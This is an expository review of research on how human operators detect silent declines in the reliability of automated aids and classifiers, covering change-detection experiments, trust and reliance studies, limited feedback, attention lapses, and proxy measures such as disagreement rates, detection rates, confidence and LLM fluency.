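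In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) varied noise and change separately. Seventy people chose between two shapes that brought wins and losses of varying size, without being told how noisy or changeable the amounts were. They learned faster when the amounts kept changing, as they should. Extra noise did not slow their learning, and it sped up their learning when little was changing. The researchers reproduced this behaviour by making an ideal observer's estimates of noise and change coarser, until at the extreme it could distinguish only "high" from "low". On this account, people allow for noise but measure it so roughly that they mistake some of it for change.

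Evidence is mixed on whether people can tell noise from real change. *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024) reports two large experiments in which people distinguished the two by observation alone. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, by contrast, found no general slowing of learning when noise increased. The clearest evidence that people can make the distinction comes from *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (Fang and Piray, 2026), in which 2,532 people tried to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird moved about, and the wind blew the bags off course. On average, people learned faster when the bird moved more, and slower when the wind was stronger. Another 723 people showed the same pattern in tasks with only two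 possible outcomes, which are closer to a record of right and wrong labels.

Differences in the tasks' instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Fang and Piray's instructions described the bird and the wind as two separate causes, so participants knew there was noise to allow for. An operator might distinguish change from noise better after a similar explanation, although nobody has tested this with a classifier.

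### Jumpy people and sluggish people

Averages also hide large differences between individuals. Among Fang and Piray's participants, 349 learned faster when there was more noise, as if they had mistaken noise for change. Another 315 learned more slowly when there was more change, as if they had made the opposite mistake. 526 clearly responded correctly to both, and the remaining 1,342 fit none of these three patterns. Each classification rests on a single session, so it may not describe a lasting trait.

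In Steyvers and Brown's *Prediction and Change Detection*, nine people, including the two researchers, each made 1,500 predictions about which button on a grid would light up next. The lights clustered around a point that jumped, on average, once every ten trials. Some people, whom Steyvers and Brown call too "twitchy", moved their predictions after almost every light. Others waited too long and missed short-lived patterns. Both groups predicted worse than the people in between. The best person missed by an average of about 2.8 buttons, almost as good as the ideal observer, and the worst by 3.3, counting horizontal and vertical distances together.

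Steyvers and Brown reproduced much of this variation by adjusting how often the ideal observer assumed changes happen, using a different rate for each person. People who see too many changes behave as if changes were common, and people who see too few behave as if they were rare. Whether someone is too quick to report changes therefore depends on how often the system changes. Expecting a change every ten cases suited this task, but it would lead to constant false reports about a classifier that changes once in thousands of cases.

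### Why clusters of errors mislead

Random errors sometimes cluster by chance. Suppose a classifier's error rate stays at 10%. A block of ten pictures will contain three or more errors about 7% of the time. The chance that ten separate blocks all avoid this is 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 48%. So at least one of the ten blocks will contain three or more errors about 52% of the time, even though the error rate has not changed.

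Few operators count errors in fixed blocks. An operator who watches for three errors in any ten consecutive pictures has about a 75% chance of finding them somewhere in 100 pictures.

A bad block is some evidence that reliability has fallen. If it had fallen to 80%, a block of ten would contain three or more errors about 32% of the time. An operator who decides in advance to check the next block, and finds it bad, should therefore multiply the odds of such a fall by about 4.6. But an operator who looks back over ten blocks and picks out the worst has much weaker evidence. At least one of the ten would be bad 98% of the time after the fall and 52% of the time without it, so finding one should less than double the odds.

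When people judge whether a streak marks a real change, they rarely account for how many stretches they searched to find it. Steyvers and Brown give the example of a basketball player who scores several times in a row. Spectators credit the player with a "hot hand", as if the player's ability had suddenly risen. They notice the vivid streak but easily forget how many other stretches could have contained one.

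### Which mistake should an operator make?

A classifier in use gives much weaker evidence of change, and changes much less often, than even the noisiest and most stable urns in the experiments. When the possible change is a fall from 95% to 90% reliability, each picture provides on average about a quarter of the information that a ball from a 60:40 urn provides about a switch. If the classifier changes once in 2,000 pictures, its change frequency is one fortieth of the lowest that Massey and Wu used. At that rate, if an operator was sure that reliability was 95% just before seeing two errors in a row, the chance that it has fallen to 90% is about 0.3%. Almost any operator would probably put the chance higher.

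System neglect therefore predicts that an operator will overreact and report false changes, at least more than the same operator would with a precise system that changed often. This extends the theory to conditions nobody has tested in the urn task, and experiments with operators of automated aids are a better guide to how often false reports happen.

The same operator could still miss a real fall, because the evidence may look unremarkable. If reliability is either still 95% or has fallen to 90%, ten errors in a hundred pictures favour a fall by about 7.9 to 1, while three errors in ten favour it by about 5.5 to 1. Griffin and Tversky's work on coins suggests that people will nevertheless find the three errors in ten more alarming. An operator could therefore report a chance cluster of errors in one week and overlook a real decline spread over the next month.

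The operator should require more evidence before making a report that would do more harm if it were false. If a false report does harm *c* and a correct one prevents harm *b*, a report is worth making once the probability of a change exceeds *c*/(*c* + *b*). A request for a quick check might take one minute and save 99 minutes of trouble if the classifier has changed, so it would be worth making at a probability of just over 1%. If a report takes the classifier out of service and a false one does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the operator should wait until a change is more likely than not.

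When the penalty for reporting a change is small, overreaction should produce many false reports but do little damage, and an ideal observer would make many false reports too. The same overreaction does real harm when the penalty is large, unless the operator also becomes more cautious. People may not adjust enough. Massey and Wu describe a 1979 experiment in which Barry and Pitz varied the payoffs for detecting a change and found that people's behaviour stayed largely the same.

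Outside the laboratory, people may instead stay silent when acting on a change is expensive. Massey and Wu point out that changing course costs money, and that people who have invested in an existing arrangement, or who profit from it, tend to believe in it for too long. An operator who would have to challenge a supplier or halt a mission may be privately alarmed by every cluster of errors and still not report a real decline. The predicted mistake is then a missed change rather than a false report, even though the operator's beliefs shift as readily as before.

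Li and colleagues suggest a waiting period as one way to reduce false alarms. An operator who sees three errors in ten pictures could wait for the next ten before reporting a change. If reliability is still 90%, the second block will have three or more errors only 7% of the time, so waiting would prevent most false reports. But if reliability has fallen to 80%, the second block will have that many errors only 32% of the time, so the operator would also hold back about two-thirds of the correct reports. Waiting makes sense when a report is burdensome, but it is a poor rule when the operator only needs a quick second opinion.

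## Do operators notice when an automated aid becomes less accurate?

Operators can often tell that an automated aid has become less accurate, at least when they know to look for a decline and can check every output. Under those conditions, they usually report a loss of ten percentage points within 100 cases, and a loss of five points about half the time. They also report losses that never happened, more often with a mediocre aid than with a good one.

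These figures come from an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with help from an automated aid. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the results, which three of them had already published. Each person went through 12 scenarios. A scenario began with a training phase, usually of 60 screens, in which the participant learned how reliable the aid was (75% in half the scenarios and 90% in the other half). For the next 100 screens, the aid's reliability was either unchanged or 5 or 10 percentage points lower. The aid's errors were false positives in some scenarios and false negatives in others.

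Nobody told participants when the aid became less accurate. They checked each output and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become less reliable and stayed that way.

### How large a loss people report

For each stage of the task, the researchers calculated how large a loss would give a 50% chance that the participant had pressed the button by then. They fitted a curve in which the logarithm of the odds of a report rises in a straight line with the size of the loss. For an aid that started at 90%, the curve after 100 screens is

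log odds of a report = −2.359 + 0.514 × loss in percentage points.

The chance of a report is 50% when the log odds are zero, which occurs at a loss of 2.359/0.514, or 4.59 points. The same curves give the chance of a report for each loss in the experiment.

| Screens seen since training | Loss needed for a 50% chance of a report | Chance of a report, no loss | Chance, 5-point loss | Chance, 10-point loss |
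|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.67 points | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 40 | 9.65 points | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| 60 | 7.12 points | 4% | 28% | 79% |
| 80 | 5.62 points | 6% | 43% | 89% |
| 100 | 4.59 points | 9% | 55% | 94% |

The figure of 15.67 points is an extrapolation, since no participant experienced a loss larger than 10 points. Still, people rarely reported anything in the first 20 screens, when even a ten-point loss would have produced only about two extra errors.

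When the aid started at 75%, the loss needed after 100 screens was only 2.52 points, compared with 4.59 for the better aid. The difference was statistically reliable after 80 and 100 screens, but not earlier. People seem to have watched the worse aid more closely, but they were also much more willing to press the button when nothing had changed.

| Chance of a report within 100 screens | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
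|---|---|---|
| No loss | 31% | 9% |
| 5-point loss | 68% | 55% |
| 10-point loss | 91% | 94% |

A ten-point drop in accuracy raised the chance that people reported a loss by about 60 percentage points for the aid that started at 75% accuracy and about 85 for the one that started at 90%. So people were better at telling a real loss from no loss when the aid started out more accurate. The lower threshold for the 75% aid partly reflects people's willingness to report a loss on weak evidence.

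These percentages describe a participant with median readiness to press, but people differed widely. With an unchanged 90% aid, a participant one standard deviation readier to press would make a false report 39% of the time, and one a standard deviation less ready would do so about 1% of the time. Averaged over all participants, the fitted model implies false reports in about 18% of unchanged scenarios at 90% and 38% at 75%. Two operators could therefore see the same classifier make the same errors and give a supervisor opposite impressions of it.

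### Does a good start make people complacent?

Tan and colleagues suggest that people come to strongly expect a reliable aid to be right, so they dismiss its first extra errors as bad luck. That may be true, but even without complacency, an ideal observer would also be slower to report a drop in accuracy in the better aid.

Over 100 screens, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of 3, and one that is right 75% of the time makes about 25, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A five-point loss of accuracy adds about five errors in either case, but they are harder to notice at 75% because the number of errors varies more by chance. By the formula for information per case, a screen provides about half as much evidence of a five-point loss at 75% as at 90%. When the evidence is weak, an observer has to rely more on how common losses are, and in this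 experiment two-thirds of the scenarios contained one.

Suppose an ideal observer knows this and the aid's starting reliability, and wants to be right in as many scenarios as possible. After 100 screens, that observer should report a drop in reliability if an aid that started at 90% has made at least 13 errors, or if one that started at 75% has made at least 27. These rules would produce false reports in 20% of unchanged scenarios for the 90% aid and 36% for the 75% aid. For a 50% chance of a report, reliability would have to fall by about 2.6 percentage points for the 90% aid and 1.6 for the 75% aid.

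The participants' thresholds differ in the same direction, so a higher threshold at 90% is not in itself a sign of complacency. Complacency could still explain why participants were more cautious than this observer, needing about two points more at 90% and about one point more at 75%. But they also had to work out for themselves that losses were common, which could explain some of that caution instead.

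### Too good to be true?

A fairer test of sensitivity gives the ideal observer the same rate of false reports as the typical participant, 9% for the better aid and 31% for the worse one. If errors occur independently and the loss of accuracy starts at the first screen after training, the best strategy is to count all the errors and report a loss when the total is high enough. The share of real losses this strategy would detect can then be calculated from the binomial distribution.

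| Fall in reliability | Typical participant | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 55% | 57% |
| 90% to 80% | 94% | 93% |
| 75% to 70% | 68% | 73% |
| 75% to 65% | 91% | 95% |

It is hard to believe that participants were almost perfect, as the results suggest at face value. They had to learn the aid's starting reliability from a training phase in which a 90% reliable aid would typically make six errors, whereas the ideal observer knows it exactly. They also had to decide as they went along, without being able to look back over a complete record.

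One possible explanation is that the errors did not occur at random. Experimenters often fix the number of errors in advance, so that an aid with 90% accuracy makes exactly 10 errors in every 100 cases and an aid with 85% accuracy makes exactly 15. This removes the chance variation that makes a change in accuracy hard to detect. If Tan and colleagues did this, anyone who kept a tally could have got every scenario right by the last screen, and the participants would have fallen well short of what was possible. Tan and colleagues do not say how they distributed the errors, so we cannot tell from the experiment how close people come to ideal performance.

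The paper also does not explicitly say that the losses were step changes. It describes each loss as a single amount below the training level, which best fits a step between the last training screen and the first one afterwards. If the loss had started later or grown gradually, participants would have had even less evidence of it, and their results would be even harder to explain. The experiment is therefore best treated as evidence about step changes, and it does not compare them with gradual drift.

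It also describes operators at their most attentive, with a button in front of them and a standing instruction to look for a decline. Poor monitoring of a system that someone assumes is working is usually called *complacency*. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and is not cured by simple practice. An operator who also had to answer the radio would probably do worse than the screen inspectors.

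The vehicle classifier's fall from 95% to 90% lies outside the range that Tan and colleagues tested. It should be somewhat easier to detect than a fall from 90% to 85%, because it doubles the error rate instead of raising it by half. An ideal observer with a 9% chance of making a false report in 100 pictures would detect the first fall within 100 pictures about 72% of the time, and the second about 57% of the time. But an operator who applied the same standard to each new set of 100 pictures would have about a 60% chance of making at least one false report in 1,000 pictures from an unchanged classifier.

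Tan and colleagues recommend that the aid display a history of its performance. Operators would then not have to remember scattered errors, and the history might help most with the worst lapses of attention.

### Estimates that follow late

Pressing a button shows when someone is ready to report a loss of accuracy, but not what they believed beforehand. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked for a new estimate of the aid's reliability after every case. Students classified ships on a map display by a set of rules, then saw an automated recommendation they could accept or reject. After learning the right answer, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought the aid's next classification was to be correct. Nobody warned them when the aid's reliability shifted.

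In the first experiment, reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships for two groups of students, one starting at 95% and the other at 55%. It stayed at 75% for a third group. In the second experiment, reliability was 90% for the first 40 ships, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the last 80.

The students' estimates of the aid's reliability changed in the right direction, but too slowly and not by enough. Students who had used the aid while its reliability was low continued to underrate it after it recovered. An operator who responded this way would be late to notice a decline and would take even longer to notice that the aid had been repaired.

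The latest outcome strongly influenced the students' estimates, and they became more pessimistic just after an error. In this task they should have become more optimistic, because the researchers had fixed the number of errors. At 90% reliability, the aid got exactly nine of every ten ships right, so after its one error it was certain to be right for the rest of that set. The students had no reason to suspect this, and if errors had occurred independently, their reaction would have been in the right direction, though often too strong.

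Researchers later tested eight explanations of these estimates, using data from 240 students in these two experiments and an earlier one. A pair of delta rules, one slow and one fast, did best overall. In this explanation, the fast estimate replaces the slow one when the two differ by enough. It came first in seven of the eight experimental conditions and second in the other.

That was the result for whole groups, but individual students varied a great deal. For 83% of them, one of the explanations was clearly better than the rest. Depending on the condition, between 7% and 47% of these students gave answers that looked as if they had learned nothing. Such answers were particularly common when reliability dropped only from 90% to 70% before recovering, though that drop was four times as large as the vehicle classifier's. The students took part for course credit and the slider returned to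 50% before each answer, so some of those who seemed to learn nothing may not have been trying, but an organisation can't assume that all its operators are trying either.

### Reporting a change after five or six cases

In a third kind of task, people decided for themselves how long to watch. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 people wore a virtual-reality headset and watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one object every four seconds. At first, the arm sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of the objects correctly. Participants pressed a button when they felt they knew how reliable it was. At that moment, its reliability either switched to one of the other two levels or stayed the same.

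Participants pressed again when they noticed a change, and once more when they were confident about the new level. Then they said whether reliability had gone up, gone down or stayed the same.

Operators typically made their final judgement after watching only five to seven objects. They took about as long when reliability had not changed as when it had moved by 50 points, which is odd because strong evidence should allow a faster decision.

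| Change in the robot's reliability | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 25 points up or down | 48% |
| 50 points up or down | 67% |

When the robot had not changed, people did barely better than if they had guessed among the three possible answers, which would have been right a third of the time. In nearly two-thirds of those trials, they reported a change that had not happened.

Furuya and colleagues compared their participants with a simple counting rule. For a robot that starts at 50% reliability, an observer using the rule watches six objects and concludes that the robot has improved if it succeeds with more than three, got worse if it succeeds with fewer than three, and not changed if it succeeds with exactly three. If reliability has risen to 75% or fallen to 25%, this rule is right 83% of the time. Participants were right in 50% of the trials with the rise and 47% of the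 trials with the fall. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the rule assumes the starting level of 50%, while participants had to judge that level from however many objects they had chosen to watch.

The rule also does badly when nothing has changed. A robot that is still 50% accurate gets exactly three out of six objects right only 31% of the time, so the rule produces a false report of change the other 69% of the time. Participants gave a false report in 77% of those trials. Most of their false reports could therefore have come from stopping too soon, since six objects are too few for simple counting to work well. Participants who watched for longer before deciding got more answers right.

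The people working with the robot may have been hastier than the screen inspectors because they had less incentive to wait, though the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Every trial with the robot required an answer and ended when the person gave one. A screen inspector could go through all 100 screens without pressing anything, so not responding was a normal outcome. An operator's job is usually more like the screen inspector's, but it becomes more like the robot trials when a supervisor asks for an opinion on the new version by the end of the day.

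### Trust that ignores reliability

Much research on automated aids measures trust instead of asking about errors. Trust here is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Estimated reliability is a belief about how often the system is right. Reliance, which some researchers call dependence, is what the person does with the advice. In experiments, these three often do not fall together when the system becomes less accurate.

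*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) built on an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which 98 people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares. The colours were split 51 to 49, so advice from an automated aid was useful. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other, changing by ten percentage points after every 50 images. Participants knew that reliability might vary, but they never learned whether the aid had been right.

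People whose aid was getting worse lost trust in it after a delay. People whose aid was getting better also lost trust, and did not regain it even when the aid became perfect. The researchers then tested a third group, whose aid started at 70% accuracy and rose to 100%. Their trust rose until the aid reached 100%, then levelled off. An aid that starts out no better than chance seems to discourage people so much that they do not come to trust it later, although without feedback they had little chance of seeing how much it had improved.

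In Holland and colleagues' own version, people gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. This allowed a direct measure of reliance, which was how often people switched when the aid disagreed with them. Among the 80 people analysed, average trust did not rise with the improving aid or fall with the declining one. Reliance tended to rise with the improving aid and fall with the declining one. The difference between these two trends was statistically convincing, although neither trend was on its own.

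The same pattern can arise without any sensitivity to the aid, so it does not establish that people sensed the change without being able to express it. For example, someone might feel sure about 60% of the images and get 90% of those right, but feel unsure about the rest and get 65% of those right. Throughout, this person follows the aid when unsure and ignores it when sure.

A perfect aid disagrees with the person only when they are wrong, which mostly happens on images they were unsure about, so they switch answers in 70% of disagreements. An aid that is right half the time often contradicts confident, correct answers, so the person switches in only 40% of disagreements. Their final accuracy drops from 94% to 74%. The person's reliance on the aid and their accuracy both fall as the aid becomes less reliable, even though they haven't noticed the change.

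If people perform worse as an aid becomes less reliable, that is not evidence that they have noticed the change in the aid. It may show that they have not, since people who had noticed could have protected themselves by relying on their own judgement.

Telling people the right answer after each image did not make their trust follow the aid's reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people this feedback while the aid's reliability rose or fell between 50% and 100%. Those who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even after it had become useless and the other group's aid had become perfect. This difference between the groups may be less certain because the statistical test seems to have counted each person's blocks of images as separate observations. Still, neither group's trust changed as it should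 have, even though the aid's reliability changed ten times as much as the vehicle classifier's.

This result fits poorly with those of Tan and Hutchinson, whose participants responded to much smaller or briefer changes. The question participants were asked may explain the difference. "I can trust the automated system" expresses an attitude, and someone can agree with it as strongly as before while knowing that the aid has performed poorly for the past hour. Holland and Neyedli did not ask how often the aid was right, so their experiment can't show whether participants failed to notice the change or noticed it but trusted the aid as much as before.

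### Why trust, belief and reliance come apart

Trust also depends on things other than the aid's accuracy. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. In each of 40 trials, they gave an answer, received the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and then rated their trust in the aid. An error by the aid reduced trust more when the person's final answer was wrong than when it was right. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong. Errors changed trust more than correct recommendations did.

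An operator who catches most of the classifier's mistakes before they do harm may lose little trust in it as the mistakes become more frequent. Another operator, who acts on one wrong label with serious results, may lose a great deal of trust in a classifier that has not changed. A supervisor could infer little about the error rate from either operator's trust rating.

Reliance also depends on how operators compare the aid's ability with their own. In Hutchinson and colleagues' ship task, students tended to accept the aid's advice when they rated its reliability above their confidence in their own classification. This comparison did not fully explain their behavior, because the gap between their reliance on the aid and their estimates of its reliability widened after a period of low reliability.

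The comparison can hide a change that an operator has noticed. Suppose an operator classifies 80% of vehicles correctly without help and sees that the classifier's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 90%. If the operator cannot tell which labels are wrong, accepting them all is still the best policy, and the log of accepted labels would look the same as before. For an operator who is right 92% of the time, the same decline makes it better to overrule the classifier whenever the two disagree. The log would then show a sudden change in behaviour, even though both operators had noticed the same decline.

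## What can an operator notice when the right answer is rarely shown?

The two operators in that example could see the classifier's decline because they knew how often it was right. Many operators don't know this, since someone who reviews drone pictures, for example, seldom learns what each vehicle turned out to be. In the models of learning that Strickland et al. (2024) describe, a person learns how reliable an aid is by observing whether each of its decisions was correct. Without that observation, there is no prediction error to change the person's estimate.

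### How unchecked cases lengthen the delay

With the cautious threshold, an ideal observer needs about 334 checked cases to detect a fall from 95% to 90% reliability. If someone checks one case in ten, chosen at random, reaching that number takes about 3,340 cases. An operator who handles 500 pictures a day would wait about a week, compared with less than a day if every case were checked.

Rare targets make the wait even longer, because the classifier can miss a tank only when there is one. Suppose one picture in 100 shows a tank, and the miss rate (the share of tanks the classifier fails to label) doubles from 10% to 20%. The arithmetic is the same as for a fall in reliability from 90% to 80%, so the observer needs about 156 pictures known to show tanks. Finding that many means going through about 15,600 pictures.

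| Change | Cases verified | Cases before detection | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability falls from 95% to 90% | All | 334 | Less than a day |
| Reliability falls from 95% to 90% | One in ten | 3,340 | A week |
| Miss rate rises from 10% to 20% | All | 15,600 | A month |
| Miss rate rises from 10% to 20% | One in ten | 156,000 | Ten months |

An observer who accepts more false alarms would wait roughly a third as long, but the relative waits between rows would stay about the same. Overall reliability would not help the observer notice the change in the last two rows. The classifier goes from missing one tank per 1,000 pictures to missing two, so its reliability drops by only a tenth of a percentage point.

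Someone also has to find the missed tanks before counting them. They are among the pictures the classifier did not label as tanks, where their share rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. By the formula for information per case, a person checking those pictures at random would have to look at about 18,000 to detect the change.

### Why false positives come to light and misses do not

In practice, the operator's feedback is selective. Whether anyone discovers the right answer depends on the classifier's output, so the verified cases are not a random sample. When the classifier labels something a tank, someone may act on the label, for example by sending a patrol, and find a tractor, but nobody goes to look when it misses a tank.

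Sometimes the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the right answer. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a program that advises on college admissions. If the college rejects a student, it can never observe how that student would have done there. In other cases, such as long-term investments, the answer arrives too late to be much use.

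Operators can also lose feedback by not checking an aid's advice. The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University suggests this may be why people in Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment never regained trust in the improving aid. Checking seems pointless after an aid has been wrong half the time, but operators who don't check can't discover that it has improved.

Omissions are hard to notice even when someone reviews the output because, unlike an invented symptom, a missing one leaves nothing on the page to check. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of the AI judges that grade computer-written medical notes. The judges were good at detecting added or altered content, but did little better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed.

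When failures are rare, a judge can miss all of them and still get a high overall score. In a constructed example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge passes all 100 notes, including five unsafe ones, and still agrees with clinicians on 95.

### Disagreement as a substitute for feedback

An operator who never sees the right answer can still compare the classifier's label with his or her own. Lu and Yin tested whether people judge a model in this way. They gave 301 people advice from a model and asked them to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The first 20 predictions were ones most people felt sure about. The model gave the answer most people favored on 40% of them for one group, 70% for another, and 100% for a third. The researchers set its accuracy at exactly 70% in every group.

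Nobody received feedback. The people whose model agreed with them more often rated it as more accurate, competent and reliable. When the model then gave all three groups identical advice on ten harder cases, the high-agreement group changed their answers to match the advice more often than the low-agreement group did. The experiment compared different people and did not change the model partway through, but it suggests that an operator could mistake more disagreement for a decline in the model.

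Disagreement between the operator and the classifier carries some information about the classifier's reliability. Suppose there are two categories of vehicle, the operator is right on 80% of pictures, and the operator and the classifier make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 23% of pictures when the classifier is 95% reliable, and on 26% when it is 90% reliable. An ideal observer who saw only the disagreements would need about 2,800 pictures to detect this drop, slightly fewer than if one picture in ten were verified. If the operator were right 95% of the time, about 660 pictures would be enough. However, the operator would have to judge every picture independently, so the classifier would no longer save the operator that work.

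The method fails when the same conditions mislead both the operator and the classifier. If snow causes the classifier to make extra errors only on pictures that the operator also gets wrong, the two agree on those pictures. Disagreement then falls from 23% to 18%, and the classifier seems to have improved. A tired operator would disagree more often even with a classifier that hadn't changed.

Operators also need to judge each case before they see the classifier's label, because a person who adopts the classifier's mistakes has no disagreements to count. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

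### The rate of detections

An operator can also track how often the classifier reports a tank. If it normally reports tanks in 90 of every 10,000 pictures and the number drops to 80, it may be missing more tanks than before. Guan and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring for medical AI, in which a program compares the mix of recent outputs with the mix from an earlier period, without needing the right answers.

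The number of tanks can also change, and even an operator who checks every picture labelled "tank" could hardly distinguish this from a decline in the classifier's reliability. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures with 100 tanks, the classifier found 75 tanks and labelled 25 other vehicles as tanks. When its reliability fell to 90% entirely through extra misses, it found only 25 tanks and still produced 25 false positives. If the classifier had stayed the same but two-thirds of the tanks had left, it would have found about 25 tanks and produced about 27 false positives.

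That operator could also misread what had happened. The problem is the tanks the classifier misses, and it produces no more false positives than before. But half the labels would now be wrong, compared with a quarter before, so the classifier would seem to be mislabelling more things as tanks.

A classifier can also get worse while its rate of detections stays the same, if it gains as many false positives as it loses true positives. For a second experiment, Lu and Yin built models that all predicted "yes" in 70% of their first 20 predictions, although some were right on 50% of those predictions and others on 80%.

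### Confidence and fluency

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each label, such as "tank, 95%". This confidence is calibrated if labels given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. If it is calibrated, an operator could watch for a fall in average confidence instead of waiting for errors.

But calibration can also drift. Guan and colleagues describe a study of how seven programs for predicting kidney injury performed over nine years. The programs continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their stated probabilities moved away from the observed rates of injury. A single unusual input, such as an unreadable image, can also produce a confident wrong answer. So a fall in confidence is a reason to check the classifier, but steady confidence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

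All of these substitutes can fail together, as in the earlier example of an army that starts using a civilian model of pickup. The classifier's confidence and detection rate may stay the same, and an operator who doesn't know that the army now uses the pickup will agree with the classifier's labels.

Language models are a recent example of systems that fail while looking confident. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three models on 100-turn conversations. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer, such as how many crates were now there. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions did not cause the drop, since models working from the full transcript got only 10% to 14% right after turn 20 even in conversations where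 every question was easy. In those same conversations, the same models got 82% to 86% right when they received a correct summary of the current state instead of the transcript.

Şenol also calculated measures of quality that don't require knowing the right answers. Consistency is how often repeated attempts at a question give the same answer. Coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive reasoning steps. Stability is how similar the wording is across repeated attempts. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model and the only one for which Şenol had complete data on repeated attempts.

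| Measure (maximum 1) | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Between turns 6 and 15, accuracy halved while consistency rose slightly, though consistency eventually fell too. A likely reason is that the model settles on a wrong count of the crates and then keeps reasoning sensibly from it. A person reading the replies would have seen fluent, consistent arithmetic. The models were far from the strongest available and the tasks were narrow, so newer systems may not collapse in this way. Judging accuracy by fluency is still risky more generally, because a coherent argument can start from a false premise.

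### Lapses of attention

Operators can also miss evidence that is on their screen. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues that Gawron describes, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand. They also either handled the engine task themselves or supervised automation that did it. Those who did the engine task by hand detected 70% of engine malfunctions, while those who supervised the automation detected fewer than 40%. Pilots did better, but still detected fewer than 60%.

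A long run of steady performance makes a change even harder to notice. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability kept varying. After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both conditions, which fits the good results of Tan and colleagues' screen inspectors, who had nothing else to do. A silent change is therefore hardest to catch when the operator is busy and the classifier has worked at the same level for months.

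These experiments measured how often people caught individual failures, not whether they noticed a rise in the error rate, but the two are connected. An operator who overlooks 60% of the errors can count only the other 40%, and one whose attention fades as the classifier gets worse could notice about the same number of errors every week.

The evidence that Gawron reviews is mixed on whether operators notice more when they do part of the work themselves. Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with different parts of the steering automated. The pilots took longer to detect a failure in a direction they were steering by hand, and those were the only failures they missed altogether. Kessel and Wickens found the opposite in a simpler task, following a moving target on a screen. People who controlled the system noticed changes in its behaviour faster and more accurately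 than people who only watched.

Rouse proposed in 1981 that control helps if it provides direct clues to the failure and leaves enough attention free to use them. That would explain both results, because landing an aircraft is much more demanding than following a target. Labelling pictures by hand provides only one sort of clue, a disagreement with the classifier, and takes a lot of attention. Rouse's proposal therefore gives little reason to expect that having operators label everything would help much.

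Short spells of manual work look more promising. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people supervised an automated engine task and detected its failures poorly for the first 40 minutes. Some of them then did the task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more failures than people who had supervised it throughout. Giving the manual spell only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard worked about as well.

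### Showing operators how the system has performed

If the right answers become available later, they can be used in a performance display of the kind Tan and colleagues recommend. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, gave 20 people an automated aid for identifying targets. Ten received feedback on the aid's performance and ten on their own, while the aid's reliability changed by different amounts and for different lengths of time.

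Feedback on the aid was better at helping people promptly adjust their estimates of its reliability, especially when the change was large and long-lasting. It did not affect their trust ratings or task performance, so a display may correct what operators believe about a system without changing how they use it. With only ten people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust or performance. It also compared two kinds of feedback, so it can't show how much better either is than none. Still, the trust result agrees with Holland and Neyedli's finding that trust did not follow reliability even when people saw the right answer every time.

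Even a single summary figure can change how far people rely on a model. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, 466 people were told after the first 20 predictions that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, their reliance depended mainly on that figure, and how often the model had agreed with them no longer mattered much. An organisation that verified a small sample each month and told its operators the result could therefore replace a misleading impression with a better one. The result should come with a warning that small samples vary by chance. A classifier that is still 95% reliable will get three or more of 20 pictures wrong about 8% of the time, and so appear to be 85% reliable or worse.

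### Test cases with known answers

Because rare targets accumulate slowly, it makes sense to supply them. An organisation that mixes 20 pictures of known tanks into each day's work reaches 156 in eight days, compared with a month at the natural rate of five a day. Nobody has to search thousands of unlabelled pictures for misses, because the organisation already knows which pictures contain the test tanks.

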